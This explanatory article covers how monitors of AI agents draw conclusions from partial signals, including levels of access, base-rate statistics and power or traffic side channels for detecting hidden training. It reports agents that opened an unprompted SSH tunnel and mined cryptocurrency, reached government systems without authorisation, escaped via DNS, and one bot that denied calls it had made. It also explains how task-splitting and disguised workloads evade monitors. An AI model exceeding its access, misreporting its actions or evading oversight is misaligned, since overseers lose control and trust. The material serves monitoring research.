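# Inferring hidden AI activity from partial signals, and the limits on looking deeper

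## What does an outside monitor see, and what is hidden from it?

In AI safety, a monitor is an automated system that watches an AI system's activity and flags what looks prohibited. Much of this activity is the work of agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, often without a person approving each step. A monitor rarely has full information about that work, and often has only a partial signal, an observation that shows some of an activity but not its content or purpose. Examples include the address a server connected to, the number of requests an account sent in an hour, and the electricity a data centre drew. The difficulty is deciding what to conclude from such a signal and when it justifies looking at more.

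*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model named ROME, describes an incident at the Chinese company Alibaba. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. A firewall can log where traffic goes and when, but not why, and the team first assumed the cause was a common one, either a badly configured outbound rule or an intruder.

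The violations recurred across training runs with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its records of the runs. The odd traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the model's logs contained those calls. In the most striking instance, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an unfamiliar external address, meaning a connection that starts from inside a network and gives a machine outside a way back in. Nobody had prompted the agent to open a tunnel or do any mining, and the tasks required neither. The logs showed which program was responsible, but not its motive. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which is a plausible interpretation by people who were there, but not an established explanation.

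A similar trace can have an ordinary cause. *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), by the security company NewCore, describes two workplace assistants made by xAI that sent 31 requests for calendars, email, code and chat messages over five days, some of them while the owner's laptop was shut. Nobody had asked for the data, and when an employee asked one bot about the requests, it replied that it had made no calls. NewCore attributes the requests to a background check-in feature that xAI had switched on by default. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* repeats this explanation on NewCore's word. NewCore sells the gateway that caught the requests, so its alarm deserves some skepticism. Still, only the gateway logged the calls, which shows that an outside monitor can record activity missing from the agent's own platform.

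### The levels of access

The table lists several levels of access between a firewall log and the inside of a model, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Level | What it shows | What it leaves open | Whose information it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and traffic data | Which account or machine was active, when, how much, and with which addresses | Content and purpose | Account holders; the company's pattern of business |
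| Tool calls and outputs | Which commands ran, which files and sites they touched, what came back | What the user asked for, and why the model took that step | Users; employees whose files and mailboxes the agent handles |
| Full transcripts | The whole session in order: prompts, responses, tool calls and results | Whether the stated purpose is true; what happened in other sessions | Users, in their own words; confidential company documents |
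| Chain of thought | The reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts | Whether that text reflects what produced the action | Users, whose material the reasoning repeats; the developer |
| Activations | The numbers computed inside the model while it processes text | Most of their meaning, beyond what a detector has learned to pick out | Users, in coded form; the developer |
| Weights and source code | How the system works, and how it behaves on new test inputs | What it did on a given day | The developer, whose main trade secrets these are |

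The order is a rule of thumb, because a list of the addresses one employee's agent contacted at night may embarrass that employee more than a set of model weights would.

OpenAI's developer documentation separates "system data" (account details, usage statistics, billing, support requests) from customer content, meaning prompts and responses. When a customer chooses a storage region, OpenAI promises to keep the content there but may store system data elsewhere.

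Tool calls reveal much more. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) tests how well a monitor can work without access to a model's parameters or internal states. It computes 31 simple counts, rates and indicators, such as repeated actions, loops and execution errors, from the agent's text, its actions and the feedback it receives. These features are designed to catch agents that are failing at their task, which limits their value as evidence of wrongdoing. An agent that is stuck and an agent looking for a way around a block can both retry repeatedly. Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, argues in The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* that monitors should watch for a narrower pattern, in which an agent is refused and then tries another route. That pattern is better evidence than a count of errors, though a monitor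 still needs information about what the user had authorised.

A second method in the same work on web agents is to query the agent repeatedly at the same point and check whether its intended actions stay consistent. This yields information that no log contains, but the monitor is no longer only observing. For safety testing, Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, instead recommends a "silent" monitor that never queries the agent or feeds anything back to it, because an agent that recognises the monitoring may change its behaviour.

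A full transcript often removes the need to guess about a single session, but it can still be a partial signal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) points out that harmful intentions may become clear only across several interactions, as when someone probes the safeguards repeatedly or spreads the work over several accounts. Transcripts also contain other people's material, even when the agent belongs to the developer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI admitted its agents had leaked 53 images to third-party websites. These came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and anyone who opened the agents' records might have seen the images.

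Whether a monitor can see an agent's chain of thought depends on whose agent it is. According to *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a monitor can log the prompts, intermediate reasoning and actions of an agent inside the monitored environment. If an attacker's agent is outside that environment, the monitor can log only its exchanges with the system.

Activations pose a different problem because they are short-lived and systems rarely store them, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) note in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. A developer can train an activation classifier, or probe, a small detector that scores these numbers for a given kind of behaviour, but it has to read them while the model runs. An investigator with the weights and the exact input could in principle recompute the activations, but the two researchers warn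 that random sampling, changing data stores and unannounced updates make past behaviour hard to reproduce.

Sources disagree about what the deepest level, white-box access, includes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and analysing outputs, and white-box access as full access to the system, including weights and activations. It classes source code, documentation and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as white-box and typically leaves out training data, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun include training data. An agreement that grants an inspector "white-box access" therefore leaves much undecided unless it lists the items covered.

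### What nobody kept, and what the monitor does not read

Whatever its level of access, a monitor cannot inspect records that no longer exist. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have their content excluded. Even for these customers, OpenAI retains images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, and its prompt cache may hold encrypted numbers derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours. Business Standard notes that there is no single industry-wide definition of zero data retention, and that Anthropic now requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even from customers who had arranged for none.

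Other things are hidden because the monitor's designer chose not to show them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes this choice in its formal model, where the system gives the monitor the full record of the agent's exchanges with users and tools, and each monitor design works from a restricted view of that record.

A monitor can reasonably be limited to a narrow view, because reading everything closely is expensive and exposes everyone's activity. The common compromise is a staged monitor, a chain of detectors in which a cheap one screens everything and costlier ones examine only what it flags. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes a framework in which rules select certain pending actions and a language model audits only those. If the auditor flags an agent, the framework blocks the action, terminates the agent and writes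 an incident report. Each stage is an escalation, meaning a move to a more intrusive form of inspection. The drawback is that the auditor never examines actions the rules pass over.

### Three relations

A monitor's relationship to the AI system matters as much as its level of access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial advice firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can review its logs, prompts and tool calls but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so it has to reason from stand-in models and reaches a less certain conclusion.

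Most real monitoring involves one of three relationships, including a developer watching its own agents and a provider watching its customers' use. The developer owns the machines and can usually reach every level in the table. The main people with a privacy claim against it are its employees and any users whose data the agents handle. The provider can technically read a great deal, but the content belongs to somebody else, and contracts or retention settings may prevent the provider from reading it.

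Of all monitors, a regulator or outside inspector starts with the least information and depends on the developer's cooperation, or on law, to get more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts to give outsiders more information by placing evaluators inside AI companies. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face. Even on site, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

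How to respond to a suspicious signal depends on whose information the next step would expose and who would be harmed if the suspicion were wrong. Suppose a developer, a provider and an inspector each see an agent connect repeatedly to a server nobody recognises. The developer can pause its own run and open the logs within minutes, losing only some computing time if the alarm was false. The provider may be looking at its customer's own backup machine. Checking would mean reading another organisation's work, and suspending the account on a guess might halt a business, so asking the customer first is more proportionate. The inspector might have grounds to ask the developer to preserve and explain its records, but hardly to copy every transcript.

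How to monitor a run and respond to alerts also depends on the run's purpose. Lu argues that selected high-risk tests justify fuller records and a lower threshold for flagging anomalies than ordinary deployment, where false alarms take up reviewers' time and interrupt legitimate work. If an alert occurs in a well-contained test, evaluators may watch more closely and let the agent continue, but the same behaviour in deployment calls for blocking or containment.

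### Flags, findings and sanctions

A flag is a monitor's mark that an activity is suspicious. A finding is a conclusion about what happened, based on evidence that could have supported a different conclusion. A sanction is a penalty imposed on someone, such as a suspended account or a fine. Stopping a run while people investigate is a precaution and does not require a finding.

TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* covers a report by the independent researcher Rowan Howard-Jones, who judged it "highly likely" that OpenAI operated the agents behind heavy traffic to a United Nations statistics site between April and June 2026. His evidence included labels in the traffic such as CHATGPTTEST1, which anyone could have typed. OpenAI said it was reviewing the claims. Without its confirmation or its logs, the attribution remains a well-supported suspicion.

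In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system under which it can sanction a customer without its staff reading any of the customer's content. Automated checks send OpenAI a safety signal, a short alert that gives the type and severity of the suspected activity but none of its content, and OpenAI may use that signal to decide on enforcement. The customer can investigate the alert in its own records and appeal. Much of what happened then has to be established during the appeal.

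Monitoring can miss a violation. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal; according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August. Even when monitoring flags a violation, the alert can be misread. When OpenAI investigated how agents had reached outside services through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, it found alerts that had been misread as failed attempts to get out because the agent had not obtained the information it was seeking, although requests had left the restricted environment.

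The opposite error is a false accusation. Alibaba's team came close to making one when it suspected an outside intruder of something its own agent had done. When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce more false accusations than true ones.

A third harm is that inspectors can read more than they need to, whether or not the suspicion was right. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators working inside a company to come across sensitive information incidentally, and suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated operations and limiting what they may take off site. Business Standard describes similar limits at Anthropic, where staff cannot read retained conversations by default, human review is possible once an automated system has flagged the content, and the company records each access. Without such a record, people have little chance of finding out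 that someone read their conversations.

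## How much does a partial signal prove?

How far a flag should raise suspicion depends on how common violations are, and on how much more often the signal appears in violations than in innocent activity. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, where "1 to 4" means one prohibited session for every four innocent ones:

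> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds follow from the base rate, the share of activity that is prohibited. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears when the activity is prohibited than when it is innocent. The posterior odds are the odds after the investigator takes the signal into account.

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are prohibited, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Its monitor catches 90% of the prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. The monitor raises 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones, which gives posterior odds of about 1 to 111. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are prohibited, is about 0.9%.

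People often take a false-positive rate of 1% to mean that a flagged customer is 99% likely to be guilty. This mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the chance that an innocent customer is flagged with the chance that a flagged customer is innocent. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society on medical staff suspected of killing patients, compares it to confusing the chance that a dog has four legs with the chance that a four-legged animal is a dog.

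The flag is still useful because it narrows a million sessions to 10,089 while keeping 90 of the 100 violations. A flagged session is about 89 times as likely to be prohibited as one picked at random. That may justify a quick second check, but it is far too little evidence for an accusation.

### Combining two signals

Suppose the provider then checks the flagged sessions for a second signal, which appears in half of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 50. Of the flagged sessions, 45 true cases and about 100 false ones show it, so precision rises to about 31%. But the provider now misses 55 of the 100 violations, because 10 never raised the first flag and 45 lacked the second signal.

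This calculation assumes that the signals are independent within each group, meaning that the first signal doesn't change the probability of the second among innocent sessions or among prohibited ones. Suppose instead that the second signal only repeats the first, as when two alarms read the same firewall log. It then appears in all 90 true cases and all 9,999 false ones, so its likelihood ratio given the first flag is 1, and precision stays at 0.9%. An analyst who mistook the repeat for new evidence would multiply the odds by 90 again and report a probability of about 45%.

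Partial overlap is probably more common. A nightly backup sends a lot of data at an odd hour, so alarms for large uploads and night-time activity will often go off together for the same innocent customer. If the second signal appeared in 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, there would be 45 true cases and about 2,000 false ones, a precision of 2.2%. Green and colleagues explain that the probabilities for each new piece of evidence must account for the evidence already counted.

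Language models used as monitors can also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better of two answers and measured how often they went wrong on the same items. They used the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) to estimate how many independent judges would provide the same information, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, the result is about 3.5. Three frontier models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

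Choosing between answers is a different task from spotting misuse, so these figures may not apply to monitors. The formula also measures statistical information and doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right. Still, other studies have also found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from the same provider and from different ones, which suggests that buying a second monitor from another company may add little independence. A firewall log and a transcript reviewer probably share fewer causes of error than two language models reading the same transcript.

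### Axelsson's result

The base-rate problem arose in computer security long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson considered a small installation with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. He assumed 1,000,000 audit records a day and two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 20 incriminating records in a million, or two intrusions among 100,000 events of ten records each.

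Axelsson then calculated what share of alarms would be genuine. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only about 66% of alarms would be genuine at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer receives about 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of alarms are genuine. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1 in 100,000 per event, and that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

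His calculation implies that for at least half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate can be no higher than the prior odds multiplied by the detection rate. In the million-session example, that limit is about 0.009%, which allows 90 false flags, but the monitor produced 9,999. The figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore applies to Axelsson's installation and is not a universal standard.

He compared published test results with his requirement and found that several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. These included all the anomaly detectors in the comparison, which flag anything unusual for a given user or machine. Some systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on previously unseen attacks. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive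 Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still lacked a clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate must be.

Axelsson acknowledged that the paper's intrusion rate was a guess, that he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect, and that he had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. Studies of power station and factory operators suggested to him that most would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

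### When nobody knows the base rate

The provider in the example knew that 100 sessions were prohibited. Real monitors don't have this number, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table uses the same two independent signals and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision after the first signal | Precision after both signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 82% |
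| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 4% |

The same flag can justify different conclusions in different settings. A developer running tests designed to provoke misconduct might reasonably expect a violation in one run out of 100, while a provider monitoring ordinary customers may expect a much lower rate.

Benchmarks can hide how much precision depends on the base rate, because their designers include many violations to give detectors something to find. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on a set of agent runs in which 87% had failed, and found precision of 0.97 to 0.99. It calculated that one detector's precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. *StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of one monitor's alerts would be correct at "realistic base rates", but the rate it uses is 8.1%, the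 share of rogue runs in its own test set. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, under 2% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct.

A provider can estimate the base rate by reviewing sessions at random, but this is slow when violations are rare. If reviewers read 1,000 random sessions and find no violations, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. That still allows for up to about 3,000 violations in a million sessions, 30 times as many as in the example. Reviewers would also have to read the work of people nobody suspects. Without a good estimate, the provider can still calculate precision for several plausible base rates and check whether its decision would change.

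The base rate also depends on whether we count sessions or accounts. If three accounts produced all 100 prohibited sessions, the rate among accounts could be very different from the rate among sessions, so one can't be used in place of the other.

### Evidence that builds up over time

A monitor often sees a series of weak signals from the same account or agent. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he developed for quality control in manufacturing, is a method for deciding when such a series is enough to reach a decision. The monitor starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. It raises a flag if the running ratio crosses an upper threshold, clears the account if the ratio crosses a lower one, and keeps watching otherwise.

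Wald derived the lines from the error rates the user will tolerate. If the user accepts flagging 1% of innocent accounts and clearing 10% of violators, the upper line is 0.90/0.01 = 90 and the lower line is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. Suppose a signal appears on 30% of days for a violating account and 10% of days for an innocent one. Each day with the signal multiplies the total by 3, and each day without it by about 0.78. The total would cross the upper line after five days in a row with the signal, or the lower line after ten days in a row without it.

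These lines do not account for the base rate. If one account in 10,000 is violating the rules, an account that barely reaches 90 still has about a 0.9% probability of being a violator, as in the first example. For even odds, the upper line would have to be 9,999, which takes nine signal days in a row to reach.

The lower line gives the provider a reason to stop collecting data on an account, but the account can begin violating the rules the day after the test clears it. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps the running score from falling below zero, so months of good behaviour do not offset later violations. But the monitoring never ends, and over a long enough period chance alone will flag an innocent account.

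In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied Wald's approach to the elderly patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 people. According to Green and colleagues, Spiegelhalter's team suggested that such monitoring would have raised the alarm years earlier. A risk-adjusted test compares each outcome with the outcome expected for that kind of patient. A monitor of AI use could likewise compare a backup company's traffic with that of other backup companies. However, the Shipman analysis was done in hindsight, and a system monitoring every doctor would also have flagged some innocent ones.

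Each new observation is also another chance for a false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests an activation probe on calls in which an agent might leak information. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, 69% of episodes would contain at least one flag if the flags were independent. The actual figure was 59%, because flags clustered in the same episodes. Clustering also causes a problem for Wald's test, which multiplies the signals' likelihood ratios. If one unusual but innocent cause produces five signals, the test counts that cause five times.

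The opposite problem arises when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, such attacks consist of three to thirteen requests, none of which achieves the harmful goal alone. If each request is about as common in innocent work as in an attack, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and multiplying the ratios gives almost no evidence of an attack. The evidence is in the combination of requests, so the monitor has to score them together.

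*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on the same base-rate problem, notes that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise, under which a single alarm need not trigger a response.

### Looking for many patterns at once

Searching for more patterns turns up more coincidences. Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman's *Mining of Massive Datasets* gives the example of an agency that searches hotel records for conspirators. It has 1,000 days of records on a billion people, each of whom visits a hotel on one day in 100, and it looks for pairs who stayed at the same hotel on two different days. The chance that a given pair would do this at random on two given days is one in a billion billion. But there are so many pairs of people and of days that about 250,000 innocent pairs would match.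 If there were ten pairs of real conspirators, the agency would have to find them among those innocent pairs.

They recommend calculating, before the search, how many matches chance alone would produce. If that number is much larger than the number of real cases, almost every match will be false. A monitor with a long list of rules has the same problem. If an innocent account is checked against 100 independent rules, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, it has a 63% chance of being flagged by at least one. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the tolerated error by the number of tests, so keeping the overall rate to 1% would require a rate of 0.01% for each rule. Rules that are harder to trigger will also miss more violations.

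Investigators can make this error without noticing if they pick out a striking pattern and then calculate its probability. In an example from Green and colleagues, 1,000 events fall at random over a year. The chance that a particular day has eight or more is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is over 93%.

They also recount the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse convicted of several murders after a court heard that the chance of so many deaths on her shifts was 1 in 342 million. The witness got this figure by multiplying p-values from three hospitals. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work, and multiplying p-values is not a valid way to combine them. For example, twenty hospitals with unremarkable p-values of 0.5 would give a product of about one in a million. Critics of the calculation, who also objected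 to biased data collection, put the probability as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

### Innocent explanations

Even a correct probability of coincidence does not show how likely deliberate rule-breaking is, because coincidence is only one innocent explanation. Suppose that, of 10,000 accounts, 50 run nightly backups, 5 have been stolen, and 1 is deliberately breaking the rules. Large night-time uploads appear in 60% of backup accounts, 50% of stolen accounts, 80% of deliberately rule-breaking accounts, and 0.01% of all others. On average, 30 accounts would show the signal because of backups, 2.5 because of theft, 0.8 because of deliberate rule-breaking, and about 1 by coincidence. An investigator who compares deliberate rule-breaking only with coincidence would put its probability at 45%. With all four explanations included, the probability is about 2%.

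Investigators may not think of the right alternative. Green and colleagues describe a cluster of deaths on a Toronto neonatal ward that investigators first linked to a nurse, before realising that new latex products in the feeding equipment could have been responsible. The background check-in that NewCore blamed for the xAI assistants' requests is a similar kind of explanation, easy to test once someone has thought of it. Timing can also mislead. At one hospital, most deaths happened in the morning, when most nurses were on duty. In the report's constructed example, allowing for the time of day raises the p-value for a nurse's presence from 0.017 to an unremarkable 0.378.

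Suspicion can also bias the count. In another constructed example, deaths on a ward double for reasons unrelated to a new nurse. Unbiased experts would find twice as many suspicious deaths after her arrival as before. But if knowing when she was employed makes them slightly more likely to call a death suspicious after she arrived, and slightly less likely before, they find six times as many. Reviewers of AI activity can reduce this bias by classifying ambiguous events before they learn which account or agent is under suspicion.

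### Gaps and silence

A missing record differs from a record showing that nothing happened. In the million-session example, if the provider checks a flagged session and doesn't find the second signal, the probability that the session is prohibited falls from 0.9% to about 0.45%. If the second check never ran because the log was lost, the probability stays at 0.9%, provided that logs go missing equally often in prohibited and innocent sessions. If logs go missing more often in prohibited sessions, a missing log is itself a signal with its own likelihood ratio. A monitor that records every missing log as "no signal" will make poorly logged activity look safer than it is.

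Good records can make someone look worse. Green and colleagues suggest that de Berk's diligence explains part of the apparent excess of deaths on her shifts, because a nurse who checks patients more often discovers deaths sooner, so more of them are recorded during her shift. A regulator that compares developers by the number of anomalies they report could likewise penalise the one with the best logging.

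In the original example, not seeing a flag lowers the probability of a violation from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. Most of that reassurance comes from the low base rate of violations. A system aware of the signals may also avoid producing them, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that no violation occurred.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Many monitors produce a score instead of a yes or no. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* has language models rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and averages several ratings. A score of 8 ranks a session above one that scored 5, but it does not mean an 80% chance of misuse. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, for example, if about 80% of the sessions scored 0.8 turn out to be prohibited.

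A monitor's scores can be calibrated on one set of data and miscalibrated on another with a different base rate. Suppose they are calibrated on a test set in which half the sessions are prohibited. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1, and because the prior odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 9. If only 1 in 10,000 sessions is prohibited, the same score means a probability of about 0.09%. A developer can avoid this mistake by converting scores into likelihood ratios. If another monitor gives a score of 8 to 20% of known violations and 0.5% of innocent sessions, that score has a likelihood ratio of 40, which the user can combine with whatever base rate applies.

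This conversion is uncertain when violations are rare, because there may be few known cases to count. Innocent sessions are easier to collect, so developers often choose a threshold that flags a fixed share of them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares monitors at a false-positive rate below 10%. This makes the comparison fair, but in the million-session example it would permit up to 99,990 false flags. The paper does not report F1, a common score that combines precision with the share of violations caught, because F1 changes with the base rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. The choice of threshold also depends on how much harm a false flag or a missed violation would do.

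Showing that a false-positive rate is very low takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident of meeting Axelsson's standard of 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 independent innocent events with no false alarms. Even then, the rate may not hold if new traffic differs from the traffic used to set the threshold. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reports a threshold that was meant to flag about 5% of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak information, but flagged 29% of them on the test data.

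## What have outside signals revealed in practice?

Researchers have measured how much an outsider can infer from encrypted traffic, a chip's power use and a model's outputs. They staged or simulated the activity themselves, so they knew the right answers and could count the errors. AI companies have published reports on misuse by real attackers, but they rarely say how often their monitoring was wrong.

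### Encrypted traffic

A chatbot that shows its answer word by word sends it as a stream of small encrypted packets. Encryption hides the text, but not the size of each packet or the time between packets. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timings reveal what a user asked about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent each model 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

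Nearly half of this traffic was about money laundering, a much higher share than is realistic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results onto a mix with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. At a recall of 20%, meaning the classifier found a fifth of the money laundering conversations, the projected precision was 100% for 17 of the 28 models. At a recall of 50%, it stayed at 100% for eight of those models and fell to between 0.2% and 10.5% for the other nine.

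This sudden drop is probably due to the size of the test. The published figures fit a test set of about 2,300 unrelated conversations, in which one false alarm corresponds to about 8.5 in 20,000. Those 20,000 conversations would come with two on the target topic. A classifier with 50% recall would find one of the two, so its precision would be 1 in 9.5, or 10.5%. With no false alarms, precision is 100%, but seeing none in 2,300 conversations is also compatible with a true rate of about 0.13%. At that rate, precision at 20% recall would be about 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projections extrapolate from test data and recommend a conservative reading. They have good evidence that traffic patterns reveal something about the topic, but much weaker evidence that an eavesdropper could pick out one conversation in 10,000 without mistakes.

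The test used single questions on one topic, sent from the researchers' own cloud machines. The researchers expect longer conversations to leak more, but they also expect the variety and noise of real traffic to make the inference harder. Even a correct inference would not show why someone asked, since a law student or a bank clerk might well ask whether money laundering is legal.

The result also matters for privacy. A monitor that sees only traffic data might still learn that somebody asked about an illness or a political protest, even though this seems to be the least intrusive kind of access. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft have since added protections to their streamed responses. In the researchers' tests, such protections weakened the inference but did not eliminate it.

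### Telling training from inference

Some proposals for regulating AI would require developers to report or stop large training runs, but would mostly leave inference, the use of a finished model, alone. A regulator would then have to know which of the two a data centre was doing. Both run on graphics processing units (GPUs), but training also calculates how to change the model's weights and then updates them. For the same amount of text, training uses about three times as much energy as inference.

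Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs. Once a second, these report measurements such as power draw, temperature, memory use and the data moving between the GPU and its host computer. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. About 62% of the runs were training, including 421 that they had disguised. Their classifier, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), was right 98.2% of the time. It found 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

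The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. After learning from eight GPU models, it was more than 99% accurate on ordinary work on the ninth. It was less reliable on disguised training of a kind it had not seen before, detecting between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases. When the disguised training ran on several GPUs at once, it caught at least 99.6%. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this improvement partly to patterns in the traffic between chips, although none of their nine counters measures the direct links between GPUs.

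These results hold only if the counter readings are not falsified, and a machine's operator controls the software that reads the counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available models and 25 other kinds of work, and about 55% of the recordings were of training. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training. However, Gargiulo and Kulp had made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update, and a random five seconds of a real run might not contain one.

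A later test shows that such accuracy can carry over poorly to other work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used new H200 recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled all of the prompt processing, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but missed one hidden training run entirely.

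A regulator is more likely to get a meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs from a facility's total power draw. In a large run, many chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls. The method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and needs only two meter readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows without a large training run.

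All the power data in that study were simulated. The model of training power came from published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference power themselves and had no facility data to check it against. The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, and other synchronised work, including large batches of inference, might produce a similar rhythm.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window produces about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the windows into a running score, much as Wald's test does, and raised an alarm only when the score passed 1,000. If the windows are independent, the chance that an innocent facility ever reaches that score is at most 0.1%, however long the monitoring lasts, a guarantee that the CUSUM method does not offer. In simulations of a full day, the score flagged at least 87% of runs under the two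 most effective disguises. The disguise under which 13% of runs went undetected also required 93% more computation to train a small model to the same standard.

Detecting training is easier than measuring how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers measured Nvidia A100 GPUs and calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading could not rule out. The energy needed for one arithmetic operation varies, so the same reading can correspond to very different amounts of work. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because a chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. This is a theoretical upper limit, but a schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the inspector could re-run the declared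 work under observation and the operator faced other restrictions.

### Undeclared training

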